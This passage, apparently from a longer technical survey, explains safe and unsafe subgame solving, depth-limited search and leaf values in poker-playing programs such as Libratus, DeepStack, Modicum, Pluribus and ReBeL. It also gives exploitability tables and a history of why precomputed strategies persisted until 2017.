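| Max-margin | 3/8 | \$0.375 |
| Re-solving with gifts | 1/4 to 3/4 | \$0 to \$0.50 |
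| Max-margin with gifts | 1/2 | \$0.25 |
| Re-solving with equilibrium values | 3/4 | \$0 |

In a real game the program has only estimates, so the strategy can end up more exploitable than the blueprint. For max-margin solving, Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing play only inside the subgames.

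The estimates can be accurate even when the blueprint strategy is poor. In flop hold'em, one player wins about 37 mbb/h if both play perfectly. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game produced a strategy for that player that could lose 21 mbb/h, yet the abstraction's estimate of the player's equilibrium winnings was 35 mbb/h.

Brown and Sandholm also allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose the estimates are 1 for one hand and 10 for another. Ordinary re-solving would reject a strategy that lets the first hand earn 1.01, even if it cut the second hand's earnings to zero. Their "distributional" version treats each payment as a random amount around the estimate, so slightly exceeding the estimate for one hand no longer outweighs a large improvement against another.

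### Exploitability in shortened hold'em

Brown and Sandholm tested all of these methods in the same shortened games they used for unsafe solving. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h for the coarsest and finest blueprints. "Full gifts" means each subgame gets the whole gift instead of a share, which weakens the guarantee. The last column combines estimates, full gifts and the distributional version.

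| Game and buckets | Blueprint | Unsafe | Re-solve | Max-margin | With shared gifts | With full gifts | Estimates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small flop, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 24.9 | 9.6 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Large flop, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 134.0 | 130.3 | 49.1 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
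| Turn, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 424.4 | 333.4 | 113.3 |
| Turn, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 233.5 | 175.5 | 70.7 |

The methods with a full guarantee always improved on the blueprint, but often not by much. In turn hold'em, max-margin solving removed less than 40% of the blueprint's exploitability. Shared gifts added almost nothing, because the program must divide each gift among 1,755 different flops, most of which don't need it. Full gifts did better in these tests. However, in a separate test that scaled gifts up by different factors, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, and 100,000 did worse than no gifts.

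Using estimates gave the biggest improvement but sacrificed the guarantee. The version in the last column was less exploitable than unsafe solving in seven of the nine cases tested, and it avoided the failure in large flop hold'em. In that game, with the finest blueprint, re-solving with plain estimates was exploitable for 30.1 mbb/h, worse than ordinary re-solving. The distributional version, which allows for errors in the estimates, reduced this to 10.5 mbb/h.

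### Solving again after an unexpected bet

Re-solving can also replace action translation. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program builds a subgame that starts with that exact bet and solves it. The solution becomes part of the blueprint for the rest of the hand. If the opponent later makes another bet outside the abstraction, the program repeats this. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

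The blueprint has no response to the new bet, so the program can't look up what each hand could earn after it. Instead, the program sets each hand's payoff for stopping to an estimate of what that hand could have earned at that decision by choosing an action in the abstraction. It then tries to find a strategy that lets no hand gain by making the unexpected bet. This works well if the abstraction contains at least one nearly optimal action for each hand, and Brown and Sandholm found that a few actions were usually enough.

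Unsafe solving needs a different version of the method, because the blueprint doesn't give the probability of making the new bet with each hand. The program can go back to the decision where the opponent made the bet, add the bet to the options there, and solve everything from that point on, which takes more computation. If the opponent's first action in the hand is outside the abstraction, the program has to solve the whole game again.

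Brown and Sandholm tested nested solving on a version of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot and no card abstraction. The program's abstraction left out the 0.75 bet, which its opponent could use at any time.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1,465 |
| Re-solving | 150.2 |
| Max-margin with gifts, from the earlier decision | 149.2 |
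| Unsafe solving, from the earlier decision | 148.3 |
| Max-margin | 122.0 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 119.1 |

Even the worst form of nested solving was almost ten times less exploitable than translation, although the missing bet was halfway between two sizes in the abstraction. The differences between forms of nested solving were much smaller. This is strong evidence against translation when there is time to solve, but the test covered only one missing size. In full no-limit hold'em, an opponent can choose bets far from any in the abstraction, and the estimates may be worse for those bets.

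### Libratus

Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in January 2017, combined these methods in three parts.

The first was a blueprint, which Brown and Sandholm computed with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree and skips actions with very negative regret. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes it as detailed for the early rounds but only approximate for the many situations that can arise later.

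The second part was nested solving. When a hand reached the turn, Libratus solved the rest of it with CFR+ and no card abstraction, then solved again after every later bet by the opponent. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) explains that solving during play required too much computation on the first two rounds, because Libratus always solved to the end of the hand.

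The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus looked for possible holes in the blueprint by analyzing its opponents' bet sizes. It then computed responses to some of those bets and added them to the blueprint, so it had to round fewer bets on later days. Libratus used its opponents' play only to decide which parts of its own strategy to improve. Other programs typically look for mistakes in the opponent's strategy and exploit them, but these programs can be vulnerable if the opponent changes strategy.

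Libratus didn't have a full safety guarantee, because its nested solving used the abstraction to estimate what the opponent could earn after a new bet, and its play in the early rounds still depended on the blueprint. Its design relied on experiments showing that good estimates lead to less exploitable strategies than strict safety does.

### Choosing between safe solutions

Coin Toss also shows a problem with max-margin solving, which focuses on the hand with the smallest possible improvement, even if that hand matters little in the whole game. Ordinary re-solving allows $q=1/2$, which limits player 1's best average to \$0.25, but max-margin solving requires $q=3/8$, which lets player 1 average \$0.375. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that this problem is one reason re-solving sometimes does better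 in practice. DeepStack's designers, for example, found that re-solving worked better in their early experiments.

Re-solving may return a bad strategy, because many strategies satisfy its constraints. Once a strategy makes the opponent prefer to stop with a certain hand rather than enter the subgame, playing better against that hand doesn't improve the solver's result. In the real game the opponent can't stop, and may often reach the subgame with that hand.

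Kubíček and colleagues fix this by making the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally. The minimum probability for each hand is a very small number times a weight chosen in advance. As this number approaches zero, the strategy approaches one that still satisfies the safety constraints but responds sensibly to hands with which the opponent would otherwise stop. They recommend taking the weights from the opponent's range in the blueprint, which unsafe solving also uses. Both CFR and the linear program need only small changes.

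They tested this in Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and the bidding game Goofspiel, using 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones for each game. The change reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases and didn't increase it. It helped re-solving more than it helped max-margin, and in Leduc hold'em re-solving became the better of the two. With weights from the blueprint, re-solving did about as well as unsafe solving, without the risk of making the blueprint worse. CFR needed more iterations to converge, but stopping early gave results no worse than ordinary re-solving.

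The choice of weights can also prevent an improvement. In the Coin Toss blueprint, the coin is heads 60% of the time when player 2 has to guess. With these weights, player 2 guesses heads three quarters of the time in the refined solution, the most the constraints allow. Player 1 can still average \$0.50, the same as against the blueprint.

Sometimes the constraints rule out every good strategy. Suppose a blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. An opponent who chose scissors always loses, and re-solving isn't allowed to improve that opponent's result. The only strategy that satisfies this constraint is to keep playing rock, which always loses to paper. Refinement can't help because there is no other solution to choose.

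### More than two players

The safety proof works only for two-player zero-sum games. With three players, a change in the program's strategy can move money from one opponent to another. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the program switches to an action that wins 1 from Bob and pays 1 to Carol, so its own result stays the same. Bob could have avoided the loss by choosing differently, so the most he can earn is unchanged and his margin is zero. But he now loses 1 with his current strategy and could gain 1 by changing it, so the three strategies are no longer in equilibrium.

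Li and Huang measure this with the best-response gap, the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. They proved that if one player re-solves a subgame, the gap rises by at most the sum of four terms:

- The amount the re-solving player could have gained by playing better in the subgame against the blueprint.
- The amount by which the new solution falls short of that gain.
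- The total of the opponents' negative margins, weighted by how likely each hand is to reach the subgame.
- A term for changes in the players' combined winnings. This is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

After solving a subgame, a program can calculate a bound of this kind and keep the blueprint there if the bound is above a chosen tolerance. Li and Huang tested this on small poker games, counting an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes.

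| Three-player game | Harmful updates from standard re-solving | Updates accepted by the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kuhn poker | 29% | 41% |
| Leduc hold'em | 2% | 86% |

The check rejected every harmful update, as the theorem guarantees, but in Kuhn poker it also rejected many harmless ones. It is much faster than solving; in six-player Kuhn poker, re-solving took a median of 170 minutes and the check about 27 seconds.

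A rise in the gap doesn't always mean the program has become easier to beat. In another of Li and Huang's examples, with two players, the opponent can take 1 from the program immediately or let the program choose between a draw and winning 1. In the blueprint, the opponent lets the program choose, and the program takes the draw. If the program switches to winning, the gap rises from 1 to 2, because the opponent now has more to gain by taking 1 immediately. But the program's worst case is still a loss of 1.

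The theorem also requires the program to solve the subgame to the end of the game, and it applies only when one player's strategy changes at a time. Li and Huang suggest adding the check to Pluribus, a program that plays six-player hold'em at a superhuman level. But Pluribus often stops its search before the end of the hand, and Li and Huang call extending the guarantee to such searches the main open problem.

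## Searching only part of the way: values at the depth limit

Libratus couldn't search before the turn because it always solved to the end of the hand. To search earlier, a program has to stop partway, usually at the end of a betting round, and use estimates for everything beyond that point. The positions where it stops are the leaves of its search tree. Chess programs give each leaf a single number, estimating the position's value if both sides play well. In a game with hidden information, a single number per leaf isn't enough, even if that number is exact.

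### Why one number per leaf fails

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* demonstrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's choice. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
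| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mix, each of player 1's choices earns zero on average. If player 1 searches one move deep, the tree has three leaves, each with a correct equilibrium value of zero. Every strategy therefore looks equally good, even playing scissors every time, which loses 2 to an opponent who answers with rock. The zeros are right only while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium mix, and player 2 would abandon it if player 1 favored one choice.

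One solution is to make the leaf values depend on the players' ranges. If player 1's current strategy is rock 50%, paper 40% and scissors 10%, player 2's best reply is paper, so the three leaves are worth −1, 0 and 2 to player 1. CFR then shifts player 1 toward scissors, which changes the best reply and the leaf values. Over many iterations, player 1's average strategy approaches the equilibrium.

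The other solution is to store several fixed values for each leaf, one for each strategy player 2 might follow from there, and let player 2 choose among them. If player 2 can choose any column of the table, player 1's only safe strategy is the equilibrium mix. But the result depends on which strategies the designer includes. Without the scissors column, the search picks paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%. On average, this mix earns 0.4 in the search tree but loses 1.6 to a real opponent who plays scissors.

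### DeepStack

DeepStack makes its leaf values depend on ranges. It re-solves at every decision, from the first action of the hand, and has no blueprint. To re-solve safely, it needs its own range and a limit on what the opponent may earn with each possible hand. It takes these limits from its previous solution instead of a blueprint:

1. After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule. The new limits are the values its last solution gave the opponent's hands after that action.
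2. After new public cards, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the limits for those cards from its last solution.
3. After an action by the opponent, it changes nothing.

DeepStack never has to translate a bet, because its next search starts from the real pot. The old limits still apply, since they already cover the best the opponent could have done with any action at that decision.

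In the first two rounds, DeepStack searches only to the start of the next round. At that point, a neural network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand each player could hold. CFR changes the ranges at every iteration, so DeepStack has to rerun the network at every leaf each time. On the turn and river, it solves to the end of the hand.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors are below $\epsilon$ and each search runs $T$ iterations of CFR, the exploitability is less than

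$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, because it considered only a few bet sizes.

#### Training the network

Each training example had a randomly generated pot, public cards and ranges. To generate a range, the team divided the possible hands into a weaker and a stronger half, split the probability randomly between them, and repeated this within each half until every hand had its own probability. They solved the 10 million turn situations using only four actions (fold, call, a pot-size bet and all-in) but no card abstraction. This took more than 175 processor-core years. For the 1 million flop situations, the solver stopped at the turn and used the trained turn network for its leaf values, which took half a year of computing time on one graphics card.

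The flop network's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 0.008 of the pot on its training examples and 0.034 on new ones. The turn network had ten times as many examples and a smaller gap between its losses (0.016 and 0.026), so more flop data would probably have helped.

#### The abstraction that DeepStack kept

DeepStack computes a separate strategy for every hand it could hold at the current decision, but it groups hands elsewhere. Before a range enters the flop or turn network, DeepStack sorts the hands into 1,000 buckets, created by *k*-means clustering with earth mover's distance. This makes the leaf values less precise, but DeepStack can still play similar hands differently. When it searches on the turn, it also uses buckets for play on the river.

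DeepStack's search trees contain only two or three bet sizes besides all-in at the first decision, and usually just a pot-size bet and all-in later on. Moravčík and colleagues tested how much this restriction matters by solving 100 random river situations with different sets of bets and comparing the resulting hand values with those from a longer run that included nine sizes.

| Bets in the tree | Size of the tree | Total error over all hands (mbb/h) |
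|---|---:|---:|
| Nine sizes | 555,000 | 18.1 |
| Half pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| Pot, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| Half pot, all-in | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| Twice the pot, all-in | 48,000 | 64.8 |

The nine-size tree has some error because it ran for only a quarter as many iterations as the comparison. A tree with just pot-size and all-in bets came close to it at a ninth of the size. Adding a half-pot bet to those two made the values worse, so a finer action abstraction can give a worse result inside search too.

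#### Matches and local best response

The team recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands in November and December 2016. DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands. With AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the cards and from DeepStack's own random choices, the estimate was 486 ± 40 mbb/h at 95% confidence.

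Eleven players finished their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline, and DeepStack beat them by 394 mbb/h on average. It beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best, Martin Sturc, lost an estimated 70 mbb/h (margin of error 119). The average professional in this match was probably weaker than the four specialists who played Libratus. Only the top three finishers won prizes, with 5,000 Canadian dollars for first place, and most players dropped out.

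Local best response (LBR), which had won thousands of mbb/h from programs with precomputed strategies, lost to DeepStack in every setting tested. It lost 602 mbb/h (margin of error 214) when it could choose among 56 bet sizes on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its network. DeepStack may still have weaknesses that take more planning to exploit than LBR does.

### Modicum: several values for each leaf

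A network that takes ranges as input needs a lot of computation to train and run. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* presents a method that needs less, called multi-valued states. It gives each leaf several fixed values, one for each strategy the opponent might play from there, and lets the opponent choose among them. The opponent chooses separately for each of their own hands, without seeing the program's cards. Ten strategies at each of 100 such decision points give $10^{100}$ combinations, so a short list of strategies can represent a wide variety of opponents.

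In theory, the values should be what each opposing strategy earns against an equilibrium strategy. Nobody has one for no-limit hold'em, so Modicum, the program built to test the method, uses a blueprint instead. It uses the blueprint only to estimate leaf values.

For leaves at the end of the flop round, the opponent can choose among four strategies: the blueprint and versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. To make the version that folds more, for example, Modicum multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales the rest. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, all four would earn the same against it, so each would be a plausible way for the opponent to play, and the program's strategy has to perform well against all of them.

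The list for leaves at the end of the first round has ten strategies, which the team built one at a time. They solved the first round with the current list, computed an approximate best response to the solution, added it to the list and repeated. A strategy found this way can also exploit errors in the blueprint, which would make Modicum too cautious. The paper suggests reducing such a strategy's values or letting Modicum choose among strategies too.

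#### How many values a leaf needs

The paper tested how the number of values per leaf affects exploitability in flop hold'em. The program had to respond to an opening bet of 0.75 times the pot, but its abstraction contained only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. With one value per leaf, searching to the end of the first round was more exploitable than translating the bet. With more values, the search became much less exploitable than translation, and with 16 it did almost as well as if the bet had been in the abstraction from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the tree would have been about 10,000 times larger.

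#### Playing strength on a laptop's hardware

Computing Modicum's blueprint, which used the usual hand buckets and a small set of bets, took 700 processor-core hours and 16 GB of memory. During play, Modicum averaged 20 seconds for a whole hand on a four-core processor. Baby Tartanian8 took about 2 million core hours and 18 TB of memory, and Slumbot took 250,000 core hours and 2 TB. The table gives win rates in mbb/h with 95% margins.

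| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per leaf | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, search produced most of the improvement, even with the wrong kind of leaf value. The additional values turned a narrow loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot, the margins of error are too wide to distinguish the two kinds of search.

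Modicum also beat two versions of LBR, by 570 and 1,377 mbb/h, but these results are weak evidence of low exploitability because both versions were severely restricted. One had to fold or bet 0.75 times the pot on its first action and could only fold or call after that.

The paper compares how much computation the two approaches need. DeepStack took more than a million core hours to train, and a network like DeepStack's has to recalculate the leaf values about 500 times in a typical search, while Modicum needs only one calculation per leaf. The team also trained a network for Modicum's flop leaves with 34 inputs and four outputs, while a network that works with ranges needs more than 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. But multi-valued states have two drawbacks that a network trained on many different ranges avoids: they require a reasonably good blueprint before any search begins, and every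 added value makes the search slower.

### Pluribus and six players

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm extended multi-valued states to six-player no-limit hold'em with Pluribus, which they describe in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*. Computing its blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or about 12,400 core hours, and less than 512 GB of memory. They estimated that renting the computing power would cost about 150 dollars.

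Pluribus mostly plays its blueprint in the first round and searches after that. At a leaf, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses among the blueprint and three versions of it, one biased toward folding, one toward calling and one toward raising.

Pluribus kept more abstraction than DeepStack. Its blueprint groups hands into buckets on every round after the first. Its search uses buckets only for future rounds and treats strategically different hands separately in the current round. The search considers only a few bet sizes, but if an opponent bets some other amount, Pluribus can add that bet to the tree and search again.

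In the main match, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five human professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars playing poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/h after the AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 25. In a separate test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb/h with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain.

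No theorem guarantees that Pluribus approaches an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium would offer less protection than in a two-player game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks an equilibrium independently and takes a position from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. The evidence for Pluribus's method therefore comes from its results in play.

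### Public belief states

DeepStack's leaf network evaluates the public cards and bets together with both players' ranges, a combination called a public belief state. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, the 2020 paper by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, uses public belief states to turn a game with hidden information into one without any.

Suppose two players put one chip each in the pot, and each draws a card from their own deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 bets one chip. Player 2 knows that player 1 always bets with the king and never with the queen. How often player 1 bets with the jack affects the public belief state but not the public state.

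| How often player 1 bets with the jack | Player 1's range after the bet (jack, queen, king) | Player 2's average profit from calling with a queen |
|---|---|---:|
| One time in three | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 0 |
| Always | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 chip |

Player 2's range is still 1/3 for each card, so the whole belief state consists of six probabilities and the fact that player 1 has bet.

In a strategically equivalent version of the game, a referee holds the players' cards and the players can't see them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might have. The referee looks at the player's actual card, draws an action from the probabilities announced for it, and carries it out. Everyone can then update both ranges by Bayes' rule. No player in this version knows anything the others don't.

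In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single correct value, just as every chess position does. A program could therefore learn these values by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did for chess and Go. But an "action" in the referee game is a long list of probabilities. With 52 possible cards and three actions, the list has 156 entries, so a program can't try every possible list.

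### ReBeL: learning the values by self-play

ReBeL, the program that Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built, solves this problem by running CFR on the original game inside each search. It trains its value network as follows:

1. Start from a public belief state and build the tree to the end of the current betting round.
2. Run CFR on this tree. At each iteration, use the current network to value the leaves, given the ranges that the strategies produce.
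3. Average the values of each hand at the starting point over all iterations, and add them to the training data.
4. Pick an iteration at random and follow its strategies to a leaf. For exploration, one player acts at random a quarter of the time.
5. Start a new search from that leaf, and continue until the hand is over. Retrain the network on the collected data as more hands are played.

The network is random at first, so the early data is poor. But searches that reach the end of a hand use real payoffs, and searches one step earlier can then use values learned from those results. Accurate values gradually spread back toward the start of the game. ReBeL also trains a second network to produce initial strategies, which makes the searches faster.

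Training data from self-play is much more useful than data from random situations. Brown and colleagues tested both in a version of no-limit hold'em in which betting starts on the turn. When trained through self-play, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. With random ranges, the network learned nothing useful. DeepStack could learn from random data because it grouped hands into buckets, which made the input smaller, and used a hand-designed procedure to generate more realistic ranges.

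#### Choosing a random iteration during play

In a real match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't compute the true belief state. If it took the opponent's range from its own solution, as unsafe solving does, an opponent who expected this could exploit it.

Safe re-solving prevents this by constraining what the opponent can earn. ReBeL instead picks a random CFR iteration, as in training, and assumes that both players have been following that iteration's strategies. As player 2 in the rock-paper-scissors game above, it may play paper with certainty on one occasion and rock or scissors on others, depending on the iteration it picks. Brown and colleagues proved that, with an accurate network and enough iterations, this approximates an equilibrium on average. This holds even if the opponent knows the method, as long as they don't know which iteration ReBeL picked.

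The program that played poker departed from the theory by using a modified version of CFR that calculates leaf values from the average strategies so far. Brown and colleagues haven't proved that this version converges, but a network trained with it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/h, while one trained with the standard version lost by 10.

#### Results and remaining abstraction

The table shows wins in mbb/h, with one standard error. LBR had to check or call in the first two rounds, and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

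| Program | Slumbot | Baby Tartanian8 | LBR | Top professionals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepStack | – | – | 383 ± 112 | – |
| Libratus | – | 63 ± 14 | – | 147 ± 39 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 3 | – | – |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 | 881 ± 94 | 165 ± 69 |

ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals in the Libratus match, and never took more than five seconds over a decision. The result doesn't establish that ReBeL is stronger than Libratus, because the uncertainty in the human matches is large and ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by less than Libratus did.

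ReBeL doesn't group hands, not even those that differ only in the naming of suits. Its networks receive a separate probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The only important abstraction it keeps is a short list of bets, with at most nine actions at any decision. Researchers chose the bet sizes manually and varied them slightly during training. If an opponent bets a different amount, ReBeL adds that bet to its tree.

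Removing the buckets meant that training needed a lot of computing power. ReBeL generated its poker data on 90 machines with eight graphics cards each. Li and Huang's 2026 work on abstraction cites a newer method, *TurboReBeL*, which, according to its paper's title, makes belief learning 250 times faster.

Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. With two three-sided dice per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.017, compared with 0.002 for CFR on the whole game. When the whole game can be solved, doing so is therefore more accurate than searching with learned values. ReBeL also becomes impractical when a public state allows too many hidden situations to list, because its network needs an input for each one.

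### Student of Games and its successors

ReBeL always searches to a fixed depth. Student of Games, which Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a small tree and grows it during the search, alternating between running CFR on the current tree and adding positions along promising lines of play. It can therefore look many moves ahead in chess or Go without examining every alternative, while still using ranges in games with hidden information. As in ReBeL, a network supplies the leaf values and improves through self-play.

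The same algorithm learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which several players hunt an opponent whose position is usually hidden. It beat Slumbot at poker and the best existing program at Scotland Yard. It played chess and Go well, but not as well as specialized programs such as AlphaZero. Its main advance was to use one method for games with and without hidden information.

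*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that started as an adaptation of ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and many random events can follow, so each search needs far more data than in poker. The program simplifies the game by grouping each Pokémon's remaining health into coarse ranges and assuming that the opponent already knows the program's hidden choices. With this assumption, it has to track beliefs about only the opponent's side, but it can't benefit from keeping its own choices secret.

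### Building buckets during the search

Search also allows a program to design buckets for the current situation. A low pair may be worth playing if both players check to the river and nearly worthless after large bets, so the best grouping depends on how the hand has gone. Buckets computed in advance usually ignore this. Li and Huang (2025), in *Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, make new ones before each search with a method called EVPA:

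1. Ten neural networks estimate how much each hand will earn at every point in the tree.
2. The program uses the highest and lowest of the ten estimates to find actions that are clearly inferior for a given hand, and removes them permanently.
3. It groups the remaining hands by their average estimates, both at the current decision and at later points. This takes less than a second.
4. CFR solves the smaller tree.

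The trees were 43% to 80% smaller than before. Li and Huang trained the networks on solutions from their own copy of DeepStack but left the players' ranges out of the inputs. As a result, training took four days, compared with 70 for the DeepStack copy, and the estimates reflect typical equilibrium play. That is probably good enough for deciding which hands are similar. Permanently removing an action is riskier, because a call that loses money against a typical range can be correct against an opponent who bluffs more.

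EVPA beat the DeepStack copy by 930 ± 23 mbb/h when each program was limited to 10 million visits to information sets per search. The advantage fell to 202 ± 31 with 100 million visits and 82 ± 60 with a billion. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reaching a good strategy sooner than the DeepStack copy does. Against Slumbot, EVPA won 96 ± 43 mbb/h with 0.2 seconds of solving time and about the same, 100 ± 68, with 2 seconds.

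A program can also learn the abstract game itself. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a method that learns from play how to group situations and how the resulting smaller game works. It then searches that game to a limited depth. The method uses multi-valued states at the leaves, so it can learn the groups and the leaf values at the same time. A network based on public belief states would need a second stage of training after the abstraction was finished.

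## Why precomputation lasted until 2017

### How long the delay was

IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration* describes Libratus as the culmination of two decades of game-solving research in Sandholm's laboratory. Research on computing equilibria goes back about that far, and an efficient linear program for game trees existed by 1994. Poker abstraction is more recent, with Shi and Littman's first experiments dating from 2000 and the PsOpti programs for limit hold'em from 2003, fourteen years before Libratus. The annual competition added no-limit hold'em only in 2007, so precomputation led in that game for about ten years before search overtook it.

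Some programs already used search before 2017. In 2006, GS1 solved the last two rounds of limit hold'em during play. Tartanian6, an earlier no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon than Claudico, had a form of endgame solving, and Claudico used it on every river in 2015. In 2017, programs began to search much earlier in the hand and to rely on search for much more of their play.

### Missing methods

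Until Burch and colleagues published safe re-solving in 2013, nobody knew how to solve part of a hand without adding weaknesses, which is one explanation for why precomputation lasted. But the discovery had little immediate effect. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in their Libratus paper that safe methods had been known for three years, but programs didn't use them because these methods did significantly worse than unsafe solving in direct play. Ganzfried had heard the same from the method's inventors in 2015.

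Libratus itself used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the turn, and safe solving for every later decision. Brown and Sandholm chose the unsafe method for that first step because it often works well and needs less precomputed information. The lack of a safety guarantee therefore can't have been the main obstacle. Earlier programs lacked a way to respond to unexpected bets without translating them, and a form of safe solving that also won matches. Brown and Sandholm achieved the second by using estimated values.

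The lack of good leaf values was a more serious obstacle. Until DeepStack's networks, a no-limit program had no reliable way to stop its search before the end of the hand, so searching on the flop was infeasible and searching on the turn took a lot of computation. Libratus searched on the turn by using 50 nodes of Bridges, a new supercomputer, for each game, with 128 GB of memory per node. According to TOP500's *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*, Bridges was 33 times faster than Blacklight, the computer behind Claudico. A year after Libratus, Modicum could search from much earlier in the hand on four processor cores because it had usable leaf values.

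### Larger abstractions kept winning

Precomputation also kept improving. Tartanian7, which won the 2014 no-limit competition, is the clearest example. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes how its developers spread CFR over a supercomputer whose processors were slow to read each other's memory. They grouped the possible flops into 60 clusters and gave each cluster to a different part of the machine, so that a simulated hand could then finish without looking up data stored elsewhere.

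This let them solve an abstraction with 66 billion information sets, six times as many as any earlier no-limit program had used. The run took 1,200 hours on 961 cores. At every stage of the run, the larger abstraction did better against both of the strongest 2013 programs than a smaller one solved on a single large server. In the competition, Tartanian7 beat all 13 opponents by statistically significant margins.

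Even small changes to a precomputed strategy could improve play as much as search. Brown and colleagues tried a new rule for rounding Tartanian7's probabilities. The rule groups all bet sizes together before choosing between folding, calling and betting. Otherwise, a program with many similar bets might call just because each single bet has a low probability. Under the rule, the program also folds whenever the probability of folding is above a threshold.

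| Change to the program | Gain against Hyperborean (mbb/h) | Gain against Slumbot (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|---:|
| New rounding rule, compared with no rounding | 9 | 93 |
| Endgame solving, averaged over all hands | about 26 | about 9 |

The second row scales down Ganzfried and Sandholm's results because only about 30% of hands counted in their test. The margins of error are wide and the two tests used different versions of the program, but a team looking at these numbers in 2014 had no reason to expect search to matter far more than everything else. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, recalls that the annual event "turned into a competition of scaling models".

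### What the competition rewarded

The competition's rules made search harder. In 2006, the organizers held a slow event, with one minute per hand, to accommodate Carnegie Mellon's program. University of Alberta (2006) warned that this event might not be repeated and that the program would need to play substantially faster. Speed mattered because there were so many hands to play. At a minute each, 12,000 hands take 200 hours and 40,000 take almost four weeks, unless the organizers split them among several machines.

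The slow program's results weren't a strong argument for an exception either. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that GS2 entered only the event with 12,000-hand series and came third of four. It lost 184 mbb/h to Hyperborean and 120 to BluffBot, a hobbyist's program.

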